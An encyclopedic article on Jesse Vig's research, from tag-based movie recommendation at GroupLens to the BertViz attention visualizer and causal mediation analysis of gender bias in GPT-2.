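# Jesse Vig: from recommender systems to interpreting language models

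## Career in outline and doctoral research on movie tags, 2009 to 2012

Jesse Vig is a computer scientist who studies how people can understand and steer machine learning systems. Vig began publishing in 2009 as a doctoral student working on movie recommendation at the University of Minnesota, then moved to the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), an industrial laboratory in California, and later to Salesforce Research, part of the business software company Salesforce. Vig is best known for BertViz, an open-source tool that displays part of the inner workings of language models, and for a 2020 study that traced gender bias to particular components of such models. The csauthors.net bibliography *Jesse Vig* lists at least 29 papers between 2009 and 2025, with a gap from 2013 to 2018.

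Vig's early papers are about recommender systems, software that predicts which items a person will like, usually from ratings. His later ones are mostly about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict words in text. BERT, GPT-2 and today's large language models use a neural network design called the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its central operation, attention, sets how much each token draws on the others. Each layer of a transformer contains multiple attention heads, each with its own pattern of attention. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs.

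The evidence for Vig's education is uneven. Papers from 2009 and 2010 list a University of Minnesota address for Vig, and Ward (2011), in the Minneapolis Star Tribune article *Movie website has everything but popcorn*, described a graduate student in computer science who had built software for a doctoral program. An unsigned promotional profile, me.sh's *Jesse Vig*, is the source for the completed doctorate and the only source for an earlier mathematics degree from Oberlin College. It also mentions study at Wesleyan University. The csauthors.net bibliography has a category for doctoral theses but lists none under Vig's name. Still, the doctorate fits the rest of the record well, since Vig presented a dissertation project in 2010 and went on to research posts.

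### GroupLens and MovieLens

Vig did his doctoral work at GroupLens, a research group in the University of Minnesota's computer science department. GroupLens' *Tag Genome Data Set README* dates the group's start to 1992. The group's first recommender covered articles on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. John Riedl was the professor behind the system, and his early clients included Amazon.com, according to the student newspaper Minnesota Daily in October 2010. The system used collaborative filtering, which finds people whose past ratings agree with a user's and recommends what those people liked.

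In 1997 GroupLens launched MovieLens, a free website where people rate films on a scale of up to five stars and get recommendations. The group also runs field experiments on the site, testing new interfaces and algorithms on people who come to find a film. By the time Vig began publishing, MovieLens had more than 15 million ratings from about 162,000 users, according to *Tagommenders* (Sen, Vig and Riedl, 2009). Only about 1,200 people used the site each week.

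Shilad Sen, the first author of that paper, was Vig's other close collaborator. Sen had just finished a doctorate at Minnesota and was by then at Macalester College. Sen studied tags, the words or short phrases that users attach to an item, such as "quirky" for a film. According to *Nurturing Tagging Communities* (Sen, 2009), a few graduate students and a part-time volunteer maintained the MovieLens film database until January 2006, when the site let users add their own tags.

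Collaborative filtering works from patterns in ratings and uses no information about the films, not even that "Toy Story" is animated. Tags gave the researchers that information in words that people already use. But MovieLens users judged more than half of the tags to be of low quality, according to Sen, and the collection included entries such as "bah" and "Erlend's DVDs".

### Explaining a recommendation

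Vig (2010) explained the aim of this research most clearly in *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces*, a short paper for the doctoral consortium of a 2010 conference on user interfaces. The paper describes a typical recommender as having a very narrow dialog with its users, who enter star ratings and get back a list of titles with predicted ratings. This is quick and takes little thought, but users never learn which qualities of a film led to its recommendation, and the system never receives their reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Vig's stated goal was to use tags "to widen the channels of communication" in both directions.

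*Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009) introduced tags as a way for a recommender system to explain its recommendations to users. Vig reasons that the user has presumably not seen the recommended film, so there is no direct relationship between them and any explanation has to connect the two through something else. Netflix at the time used other films that the user had rated highly. Other designs used people with similar taste, or fixed features such as genre and director. A tagsplanation uses a tag, which requires two quantities.

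One is tag preference, the user's feeling about a tag. The system infers it from ratings: if Maria has given five stars to every film that carries the tag "action", she probably likes action. The other is tag relevance, how strongly a tag describes a film. Here the method is less obvious. The system takes the preference for a tag across many users and checks how closely it goes together with their ratings of a given film:

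relevance of tag *t* to film *m* ≈ correlation, across users, between preference for *t* and rating of *m*

If people who strongly prefer action tend to rate "Die Hard" highly, the system treats action as highly relevant to "Die Hard". The explanation then combines a tag's relevance to the film with the user's preference for that tag. For example, the system recommends "Fargo" to Maria because "Fargo" is very quirky and Maria likes quirky films.

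Inferring tag preference is harder than the example of Maria suggests, because a tag can matter a lot to one film and hardly at all to another. In an example from Sen and colleagues, "cars" made up 9 of the 38 tags users had applied to "Gone in 60 Seconds" but only 1 of the 36 applied to "Cast Away", so a high rating for the first film is much better evidence of a taste for cars. Their inference methods worked better when they took such differences into account. To test eleven methods, they invited 8,361 active users to rate tags directly; 995 did so, giving about 118,000 answers, 28% of them "unsure". Algorithms that recommended films from the inferred tag preferences ranked films better than the leading algorithms of the day, so tags could improve recommendations as well as explain them.

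The relevance measure relies on a correlation of tastes, which can misdescribe a film. If action fans also loved a slow courtroom drama, the formula would make the drama look like an action film. A tagsplanation also does not trace the computation behind a recommendation. Separate algorithms produce the tag values, and the explanation offers a reason that fits the user's ratings but may not reflect how the recommender chose the film.

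Vig, Sen and Riedl tested whether people found such reasons useful in a survey on MovieLens, where the same people judged four versions of the tagsplanations display. Two versions showed both relevance, as a bar, and preference, as a row of stars, but one sorted the tags by relevance and the other by preference. A third showed only relevance, and a fourth only preference. Participants rated how well each display helped them understand why the system had recommended the film, decide whether they would like it, and tell whether it suited their current mood. Vig reports that both quantities contributed to all three goals and that over 80% of the people who evaluated the best version agreed that it helped. According to a reader's second-hand notes, posted on BibBase with the paper's abstract, the best version showed both quantities and sorted the tags by relevance. Also according to the notes,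 preference mattered more for understanding a recommendation, and relevance mattered more for matching a mood.

Vig also asked participants about films they had already seen, where they could check the explanation against their own knowledge. Over 80% again agreed that the explanation was good. This result is more telling than the first, since someone who has not seen a film can easily find a wrong explanation helpful. But both results are based on opinions, and the study did not measure whether people who saw tagsplanations went on to choose films they enjoyed more.

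Vig reports that users preferred subjective tags, such as "funny", "poignant" or "witty", to factual ones in explanations. Earlier research at GroupLens had found that MovieLens users generally preferred factual tags. The two findings may be compatible, because a tag that helps people look up a film may not help them decide whether to watch it.

### Letting users answer back

Vig, Soukup and colleagues (2010) also studied how users could give information to the system. Their design, described in *Tag Expression*, ran on MovieLens from May to August 2009 and let users indicate whether they liked, disliked or felt neutral about each tag. Someone reviewing "Speed" could like the action, dislike Keanu Reeves and be neutral about Sandra Bullock. Each feeling applied to a tag on a particular film, so a user could like Arnold Schwarzenegger in "Terminator" and dislike him in "Kindergarten Cop".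 Over the three months, 553 users entered 27,773 of these judgments.

MovieLens then colored each tag by the community's average feeling, from blue for liked through gray to red for disliked. The designers knew that the average hid disagreement. For the tag "violent" on "In Bruges", three people were positive, one neutral and four negative, which gives a mean of −0.125. Seven neutral votes and one negative vote would give the same mean. The designers considered a red-and-blue checked pattern for controversial tags but dropped it because the screen already used font size and color.

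Movie Tuner, the main product of Vig's doctoral years, belongs to a family of recommender systems in which users criticize a suggestion and get a new one. An early example, the restaurant recommender Entree, accepted requests for somewhere "less expensive" or "more quiet". Designers of such systems usually fixed a short list of qualities in advance, which suits products like digital cameras, where price and zoom cover much of what matters. Vig instead took the qualities from over 1,500 movie tags, so that a user could ask for a film like "Pulp Fiction" but with more action.

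To answer that request, the system needs to place every film on a scale for action, including films that nobody has tagged "action". This time, Vig and colleagues asked MovieLens users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well particular tags described particular films, and collected ratings for over 50,000 film-tag pairs. They then trained four kinds of regression model to predict these ratings from what the community had already contributed, including tags, star ratings and written reviews. A trained model can also predict ratings for pairs that no one has rated.

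The best model's predictions differed from users' answers by an average of 0.85 points on a five-point scale (the mean absolute error). The figure comes from tenfold cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into ten parts and test the model on each part after training it on the other nine. The error is not small, but part of it must come from raters disagreeing about how quirky a film is, for example, and Vig gives no measure of that disagreement. The system can still work with some error because a request for "more action" depends on the order of films along the scale, and an error of this size will obscure small differences between films but not large ones. Users did see some mistakes, such as the tag "serial killer", which Ward found listed for "The Social Network".

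Once it has these values, the system answers a request such as "more action than Pulp Fiction" by looking for films that differ noticeably in that quality but are otherwise fairly close to the original. Vig remarks that someone who wants a less violent "Pulp Fiction" will probably not be happy with "The Sound of Music". The two requirements can conflict, and Vig ran a field study that examined, among other questions, how to balance them.

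The other question was which tags to show, since 1,500 were too many to read through. One method picked the tags most relevant to the film, and a second picked those that would divide the neighboring films most evenly, so that each click on "more" or "less" narrowed the choice as much as possible. Both methods kept near-duplicates off the list. For "Pulp Fiction" the screen showed "action", "classic", "surreal", "nonlinear" and "disturbing", each with a bar for its relevance and buttons for "less" and "more". Users could type in any other tag, and could lock one request while adding another, to ask for less violence and more action at once.

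Vig compared the qualities of a film to the positions on a sound mixer when speaking to the Minnesota Daily, and told Ward that Movie Tuner combined "machine intelligence with user control". In Vig's own example, asking for a film that was grittier, more realistic and more intelligent than "Mission: Impossible" led to "The Bourne Identity", which became one of Vig's favorite films.

The field study began on July 14, 2010. The researchers tested two versions of each method and randomly assigned users to one of the four combinations. In the first three weeks, 1,600 people looked at Movie Tuner, and 700 of them used it to make about 7,000 requests, an average of about ten each. The full trial ran for seven weeks and covered 2,531 users, and the researchers also surveyed people about their experience. Vig, Sen and Riedl published the completed work in 2012.

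### The tag genome

By then the table of relevance values was called the tag genome. It describes a film by its scores on a common set of tags, much as a biological genome describes an organism by its sequence of genes. An ordinary tag is either applied to a film or not, but the tag genome gives every film a score for every tag, from 0 for no relevance to 1 for strong relevance, so any two films can be compared on any tag.

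GroupLens (2014) released the scores as a public data set in April of that year and announced it in a post signed jvig, *Tag Genome Dataset Released*. The data set covers 9,734 films and 1,128 tags, or about 11 million values. In the documentation, GroupLens warns that scores may be slightly less accurate for very obscure films because there is less data on them. Movie Tuner displayed only tags that more than 50 different users had applied, which helped exclude personal tags such as "Erlend's DVDs".

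Other researchers have since used the genome for purposes very different from Movie Tuner's. *Multi-Task End-to-End Training Improves Conversational Recommendation* (2023) describes a system that recommends films during a written conversation. For each film, its developers randomly chose one to five of the tags that scored above 0.8 and trained the model to produce the title from them. GroupLens' *Book Genome Dataset* extends the idea to books, with one set of scores from the 2012 method and another from an algorithm that Kotkov and colleagues published in 2021.

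## PARC and the first tools for seeing attention, 2012 to 2019

Patents fill part of the gap in Vig's bibliography between 2012 and 2019. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Jesse Vig* starts with two inventions in health software. In April 2013 PARC applied for a patent on a general platform for health and wellness programs. The designer of a program supplies a set of definitions, and the software builds a working program from them using the platform's existing modules. Vig was one of eight inventors, along with Ashwin Ram, Michael Youngblood and Peter Pirolli. Seven of the eight, including Vig, were also inventors on a June 2014 application for software that uses sensor data to check whether a person has met a goal in a plan and then sends an alert to their phone.

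The third invention, from October 2016, is closer to Vig's later work on language. The system transcribes a recorded conversation, such as a customer-service call, and uses the text and the recording's acoustic features to divide the conversation into parts. A company could then compile statistics from a large collection of calls. Vig is the first of the eight inventors, who also include Kyle Dent, Daniel Bobrow and Eric Saund.

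Papers from April and June 2019 give a PARC address for Vig, and they are better evidence of when Vig's time there ended than patent filing dates. PARC filed an application naming Vig and Dent, for software that suggests replies to messages, as late as January 2021, after Vig had moved to Salesforce. The patent list also includes a hydrogen-fueling patent whose inventors include a Jesse Schneider and a Bjarne Vig, but no Jesse Vig.

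### BertViz

The 2019 papers are about attention in transformers, and two of them present BertViz. The tool's public code repository dates from December 16, 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. BERT had come out earlier that year. The repository's homepage link leads to Vig's blog post "Deconstructing BERT, Part 2", about visualizing the inner workings of attention.

Attention is appealing to visualize because it consists of weights between pairs of tokens, which a program can draw as lines. But the larger version of BERT has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, so it produces 384 sets of weights for a single sentence.

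Llion Jones had built a tool for visualizing attention in 2017, as part of the open-source library Tensor2Tensor. It showed the heads of one layer at a time, with their patterns drawn on top of each other, and it worked with encoder-decoder models, in which one part of the network reads a text and another part writes a new one. BERT has only the reading part, and GPT-2 has only the writing part. In *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019), Vig wrote that BertViz extended Jones's tool by supporting BERT and GPT-2 and adding two displays, the model view and the neuron view.

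The head view closely follows Jones's design. It prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Thicker lines mean more attention, and colors distinguish the heads. The user can select a single token or, for BERT, show only the attention from one sentence to another. Some patterns are easy to recognize. In one GPT-2 head, each word attends to the word before it, and in another, attention spreads about evenly over all the earlier words. Other heads connect items in a list to each other or an acronym to related words.

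*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents detecting bias as an example use of this view. Vig gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He", and let the model continue. After "She", the model wrote a reply to the question, implying that "she" is the nurse. After "He", it wrote that he asked her whether she had ever had a heart attack, implying that "he" is the doctor. Vig then found a head that seemed to link pronouns to the people they refer to. There, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor".

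The example is suggestive, but it covers only one pair of prompts and one head, and Vig wrote only that the model "may" encode gender bias. The head's pattern, as drawn in the lines, matches the biased output, but this doesn't show that the head produces it, since other parts of the network could have the same effect with this head switched off. The following year, Vig took up the question of whether such components produce the bias, using causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of an effect passes through a particular component.

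The model view shows every head in a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. It helps researchers find the few heads that matter for a task. Someone studying how BERT detects paraphrases, for example, would want heads that connect words across the two sentences, which appear in the grid as a cross-hatch shape. The view also showed that many heads in GPT-2, oddly, put all their attention on the first token. Vig called this a null pattern and suggested that it occurs when the text lacks the feature a head detects.

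### How the neuron view traces attention weights

The neuron view shows where the weights come from. For every token, each head computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key, with 64 numbers in each for the models that Vig examined. BertViz calls the individual numbers neurons. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

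weight of *j* for *i* = softmax over *j* of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here qᵢ · kⱼ is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The length of each list is *d*. The softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. In BERT, *j* runs over the whole text. In GPT-2, it runs only over the current token and earlier ones, because the model predicts text from left to right.

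As a small example, suppose that the lists have two numbers instead of 64, that the query is (2, 1), and that there are two tokens to attend to. The neuron view lays out the calculation in much the same order as this table:

| Token | Key | Query × key, number by number | Dot product | Divided by √2 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.67 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

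Token A gets about two thirds of the attention, and the third column shows that its score comes entirely from the first neuron. BertViz displays this column as blue and orange bands. With 64 neurons, the bands let a researcher see which neurons drive a pattern.

Vig applied this to the GPT-2 head that spreads its attention over earlier words and found that the attention faded with distance. The queries were nearly the same for every token after the first, so the pattern could hardly depend on what the text was about. A few neurons seemed to account for most of the fading. Vig proposed, but did not test, that changing those neurons would control how far back the head attends. Such control might be useful for writing a scientific text with a long context or a children's story with a short one.

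Each token also has a third list, called its value. The head uses its weights to average these values and passes the result on. BertViz does not display values, though Vig named them as a future addition in both papers.

### Attention and grammar in GPT-2

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), Vig and Yonatan Belinkov, a researcher at Harvard and MIT, measured attention over a large body of text because striking patterns in individual sentences may not hold in general. They studied the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and sampled 100,000 sentences from 10,000 English Wikipedia articles. GPT-2's training data had not included Wikipedia. They computed statistics from 10,000 of the sentences and searched all 100,000 for examples.

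The null pattern was very common. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token of the sentence, and for some heads over 97% did. Vig and Belinkov left this attention out of their analysis, so their results describe the remaining 43%.

They first measured how much of each head's attention goes to each part of speech. One head in layer 9 (the layers are numbered from 0 to 11) gave nouns 43% of its attention, compared with an average of 21% over all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave that part of speech more than double its average share. The five heads that focused most on determiners, such as "the", were all in the first four layers, and the five that focused most on proper nouns were all in the last three. This fits earlier findings that deeper layers deal with higher-level properties of text.

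Next they compared attention with dependency relations, the grammatical links between words, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Their measure is a simple proportion:

dependency alignment = attention between grammatically linked tokens ÷ all attention

Alignment was strongest in what Vig and Belinkov call the middle layers, with the highest values in layers 2 to 4. The head with the highest score, 0.42, attends to the previous token whatever the text contains. Neighboring tokens in this corpus have a 42% chance of being grammatically linked, so a head can score well without responding to grammar. Vig and Belinkov point this out, and they also measured how much a head's pattern changes between sentences to separate heads that respond to content from those that follow position.

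The third measure was the average number of tokens that attention spans. It was greatest in the deepest layers and smallest in layers 2 to 4. Heads with longer average distances tended to align less with grammatical dependencies (a correlation of −0.73). This is expected, because the chance of a grammatical link falls from 0.42 for neighboring tokens to 0.07 at a distance of five and 0.02 at ten. Distance may therefore explain much of the result on grammar. The head with the longest average distance, 14.2 tokens, focused on words in repeated phrases.

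Vig and Belinkov got some of their clearest results when they searched for examples, ranking sentences for each head by the largest single attention weight. A head in the last layer attended from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", probably because the town's name helps predict the state. Another attended from a partly written acronym to the words that would supply its next letters. Such heads make sense in a model trained to predict the next token. But most heads responded to more than one kind of pattern, so a short label will usually leave something out.

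### The dispute over attention as explanation

While Vig was working on these papers, other researchers were arguing about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace started the dispute in early 2019 with "Attention is not Explanation". They studied LSTMs with a single attention layer before the output. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

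Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) summarize the experiments in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace tested two things they would expect of an explanation. First, attention should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how the output changes when the word is removed. It agreed only weakly. Second, if the weights are the reason for a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. But when Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, they often got nearly the same output.

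Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter found the first result convincing but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. Film reviews in the data averaged 179 tokens and the output was a single number, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights produce the same answer. No trained model had produced the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only possible one.

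In their own experiments, they first tested whether the models needed attention. They set all the attention weights equal and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. On two news-sorting tasks the score hardly changed (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so those tasks could not be used to settle questions about attention. On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

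They then moved the attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately from its neighbors. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the weights from the LSTM. They also trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. The weights from these models gave the simple network much lower scores than the original weights did, 0.503 compared with 0.753 on diabetes and 0.700 compared with 0.905 on film reviews. On a fourth task, about anemia, the two sets of weights did equally well.

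These results are good evidence that learned attention usually reflects which words matter for a task, but weaker evidence that the weights show why a model made a particular prediction. Neither side tested transformers, where attention weights are harder to interpret. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and after the first layers each position already mixes information from several tokens. A line that ends at "nurse" in a deep layer may represent information that came from elsewhere in the sentence.

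Later work mostly narrowed the claim. Serrano and Smith removed words to see how quickly a model's decision flipped, and found that attention predicted a word's importance better when combined with its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes this result and distinguishes explanations that people find convincing from those that reflect how the model works. An explanation can have either quality without the other, a problem that Vig's tagsplanations also had. Other researchers proposed corrected forms of attention, such as ones that account for the size of the vectors being averaged. Bastings and Filippova, as described in *Order in the Court* (2021), asked why researchers should repair attention when saliency methods already measure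 the input's influence on the output directly.

Vig was cautious from early on about using attention to explain predictions. The April 2019 paper cites Jain and Wallace and lists testing how attention affects predictions as future work, and both June papers warn that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual predictions. Vig goes a little further in the BertViz documentation, writing under the heading "Attention as 'explanation'?" that visualizing attention shows one part of the model's architecture but "does not necessarily provide a direct explanation for predictions". The passage links to papers on both sides of the debate and refers readers who want to know how the input affects the output to other tools that offer saliency methods. On this view, BertViz is useful for forming hypotheses about a model, which then have to be tested with other methods. Vig used the doctor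 and nurse example in the same way.

Researchers still disagree about how much to rely on attention to explain a model's output. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, describes BertViz and then cautions against relying on attention weights alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a system that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and treats its attention scores as providing at least partial transparency. Its developers tested this by removing the sentences with the highest scores and checking whether the predictions changed.

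### BertViz in 2025 and 2026

Interest in BertViz has continued. In April 2025, its repository on the code-hosting site GitHub had 7,356 stars, which users give to projects to bookmark them. SourcePulse's *bertviz by jessevig* listed 7,991 about a year later. Stars measure interest, not use. Ecosyste.ms' *BertViz* shows that the code was updated in January 2026, after a long pause since August 2023. Researchers also continue to cite the work. *VISTA* (2026), on measuring the importance of tokens, lists BertViz among its references, and *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) lists the study with Belinkov.

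Some recent interpretability research fills in what BertViz leaves out, which is the information an attention head passes on. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe a head that attends from British spellings such as "colour" back to the names of nearby Commonwealth countries. An attention display would show this pattern. The researchers also translated the head's internal weights, including those for values, into words, and concluded that the head passes on information about the country. Their discussion of attention heads does not mention BertViz.

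The tool's main practical limit is size. Vig designed it for short inputs. According to the documentation, it may run slowly on long texts or large models, and some displays fail in Colab, Google's online notebook service. The number of possible lines grows with the square of the text's length. In a model like GPT-2, a 10-token sentence has 55 weights per head, and a 1,000-token document has 500,500. Users can speed up the display by restricting it to certain layers, but then they have to know which layers to examine.

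Even a fast program would not make so many lines readable. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations in LLM In-Context Learning* (2026), which maps attention in a Llama model as a network of tokens, calls the result of drawing every connection a "hairball". *AttentionViz* (2023) plots queries and keys from many texts as points in a shared space instead of drawing lines, so researchers can look for patterns across a whole collection.

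The head and model views work with most current transformers, as long as the software makes the attention weights available. The neuron view also needs the queries and keys. Vig had to modify each model's code to get them, and he did this only for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

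## Tracing gender bias through a model's components, 2019 to 2020

Vig worked with Belinkov and Sebastian Gehrmann, a researcher at Harvard, to test whether attention heads like the one in the doctor and nurse example help produce biased outputs. The three contributed equally to *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). Their co-authors were Stuart Shieber, Yaron Singer and Sharon Qian, also of Harvard, and Daniel Nevo of Tel Aviv University. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, scheduled a spotlight talk on the paper for December 7, 2020.

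The paper lists Vig's affiliation as Salesforce Research but notes that Vig did the work at PARC. Vig's June 2019 papers still listed PARC, so Vig moved to Salesforce between June 2019 and December 2020.

The conference paper is mostly about where in a model the bias effects are concentrated. A longer article, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), also examines how the components interact and how the effects divide into direct and indirect parts. It adds five models, other measures of bias, and two more Harvard authors, Simas Sakenis and Jason Huang.

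### Correlation and cause

Many researchers at the time studied language models with probing classifiers, which are small models that learn to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal values. A successful probing classifier shows that the information is present in those values, but not that the language model uses it. Other researchers gave models carefully chosen sentences and looked at the outputs. This method tests a model's behavior but doesn't identify which parts of the model are responsible for it.

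Later work supports the concern about probing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found that a model does not always use the information researchers can read out of its components.

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a change into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Vig and colleagues explain it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects their health both directly and through the aspirin. In a language model, a change to the text corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head is the mediator, like the aspirin.

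Language models are much easier to study this way than patients. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug, so medical researchers have to estimate effects by comparing groups. But a researcher can run a model on the same sentence repeatedly, changing one part at a time.

### How the measurement works

The measure of bias is a ratio of two probabilities:

bias ratio = probability of the anti-stereotypical word ÷ probability of the stereotypical word

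After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, for a ratio of about 0.14. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. The researchers then replaced "nurse" with "man". The probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rose to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

total effect = ratio for "man" ÷ ratio for "nurse" − 1 = 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

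(The result is from the rounded ratios.)

To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, the researchers run the model on "The man said that" and record the neuron's value at the word "man". They then run it on "The nurse said that", but replace the neuron's value at "nurse" with the recorded one. The text stays the same, but the later layers use the altered value. If the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.21 ÷ 0.14 − 1 = 0.5.

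For the direct effect, the model reads "man" while the neuron keeps the value it had for "nurse". The two formulas are:

indirect effect = ratio for "nurse" with the neuron's value from "man" ÷ ratio for "nurse" − 1

direct effect = ratio for "man" with the neuron's value from "nurse" ÷ ratio for "nurse" − 1

The researchers averaged each effect over all the sentences in a data set. They also changed groups of neurons together.

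The total effect in this test reflects correct use of "he" for "man" as well as stereotyping. If a model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", the ratio would be 1, but the total effect would still be 12.1.

The test for attention heads does not have this problem. It uses sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). The researchers change "she" to "he" and measure how the balance between the two endings shifts. The balance should not shift in a model without stereotypes about nurses and farmers. The mediator is a head's attention from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence.

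### Data and total effects

For the neuron experiments, the researchers combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make the Professions data set of 2,873 examples. For attention, they adapted 160 development and 130 test examples from WinoBias and 44 from Winogender, two collections for testing gender bias in how software interprets pronouns. The main model was GPT-2, in five sizes. The table shows the average total effects. Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts during training.

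| GPT-2 version | Parameters (millions) | WinoBias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untrained | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distilled | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| Small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| Medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| Large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
| Extra large | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, probably because they reproduce their training text more accurately. The WinoBias results support this fairly well. The Professions results show no steady trend, although the largest model has by far the largest effect.

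The WinoBias and Winogender averages also depend on a filter that removed examples with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the positive ones. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 WinoBias development examples and raised the average from 0.115 to 0.249. Without the filter, the averages are lower but still increase with model size.

The choice of measure matters even more. The longer article repeats the analysis with total variation distance, which subtracts the probabilities of the two endings instead of dividing them. The ratio measure shows a ninefold increase in the WinoBias effect from the smallest model to the largest. With total variation distance, the effect rises only from 0.358 to 0.456, and the Winogender effect hardly changes (0.341 and 0.364). Vig and colleagues describe their results as quite robust to the choice of measure, which is fair for the general pattern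 but not for the size of the increase.

### Where the effects are concentrated

In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on WinoBias as changing all of them. The first six heads that the selection procedure chose were in layers 4 and 5. Head 10 in layer 5, one of the three heads with the largest effects, was the one Vig had picked out by eye with BertViz in 2019. In the nurse and farmer example, it attends to the person who fits the stereotype. Another of the three attends to the words just after that person, and the third attends to the other person. A separate causal test confirmed that the head Vig had picked out matters, which is good support for using BertViz to find hypotheses.

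The 10 heads together match the net effect of all 144, but they do not account for everything the model does with gender, because many of the other heads reduce the effect.

Later studies also place the bias elsewhere. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers masked heads in GPT-2 and found the most biased ones mainly in the last four layers. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports the largest differences in layers 0 and 8 of a model with 1,024 heads. These studies used different tests, so they don't refute the 2020 result, but where researchers find bias evidently depends on how they look for it.

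The neuron results were similarly concentrated. Changing about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of that 4% were in the word embeddings (the model's initial representations of words) or the first layer. The team attributed the difference between the neuron and attention results to the data. In the Professions sentences, the bias comes from the word "nurse" itself, whereas the WinoBias sentences require the model to connect a pronoun to a person, which happens in deeper layers.

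### How the components combine

Attention heads acted mostly independently. The sum of the individual heads' indirect effects was within about 11% of the effect of changing all the heads at once. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same three data sets with GPT-2 and the newer Qwen3 models, and showed that the joint effect of two components can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

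Neurons behaved very differently. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects added up to 4.0, but changing them together had an effect of 112.3. In the largest model, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. Vig and colleagues call this synergy. Part of it may come from using a ratio to measure effects. If two neurons each double the ratio independently, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, for an effect of 3.

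For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. This is guaranteed in a linear system but not in a network like GPT-2. The longer article shows that it holds if a head's influence is the same whichever pronoun is in the text, which it found to be approximately true. When all heads were changed together, the indirect effect was larger than the direct one in every GPT-2 model except the smallest, so in those models most of the effect in the WinoBias test passes through attention.

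The attention findings carried over to Transformer-XL and XLNet, two models that also predict text in sequence. BERT and its relatives gave mixed results. Because they fill in missing words, there is no single obvious way to score a two-word ending, so the researchers tried six. In the large version of BERT, the effects were concentrated in a few heads with one scoring method but not with another. In GPT-2, the neuron effects peaked in the embeddings and then dropped sharply, but this pattern did not recur in any of the five additional models. The researchers write that they have no compelling theory for this.

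### Objections and replies

NeurIPS (2020) published the paper's four reviews. One reviewer objected that mediation analysis normally requires assumptions the paper did not state, such as that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. The team replied that these assumptions are necessary only when researchers see one outcome for each subject, whereas the team could observe every version of every sentence. The reviewer recommended acceptance, writing that the response had addressed most of the concerns.

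The reply is right about calculating the effects, but interpreting them requires further assumptions. *Position* (2026), which calls on interpretability researchers to disclose such assumptions, lists three for experiments of this type. The chosen components must account for all causal paths, the intervention must not activate circuits that are normally dormant, and the output measure must capture the behavior of interest. The third assumption is a problem for the Professions test, where the total effect mixes stereotypes with the ordinary meaning of "man".

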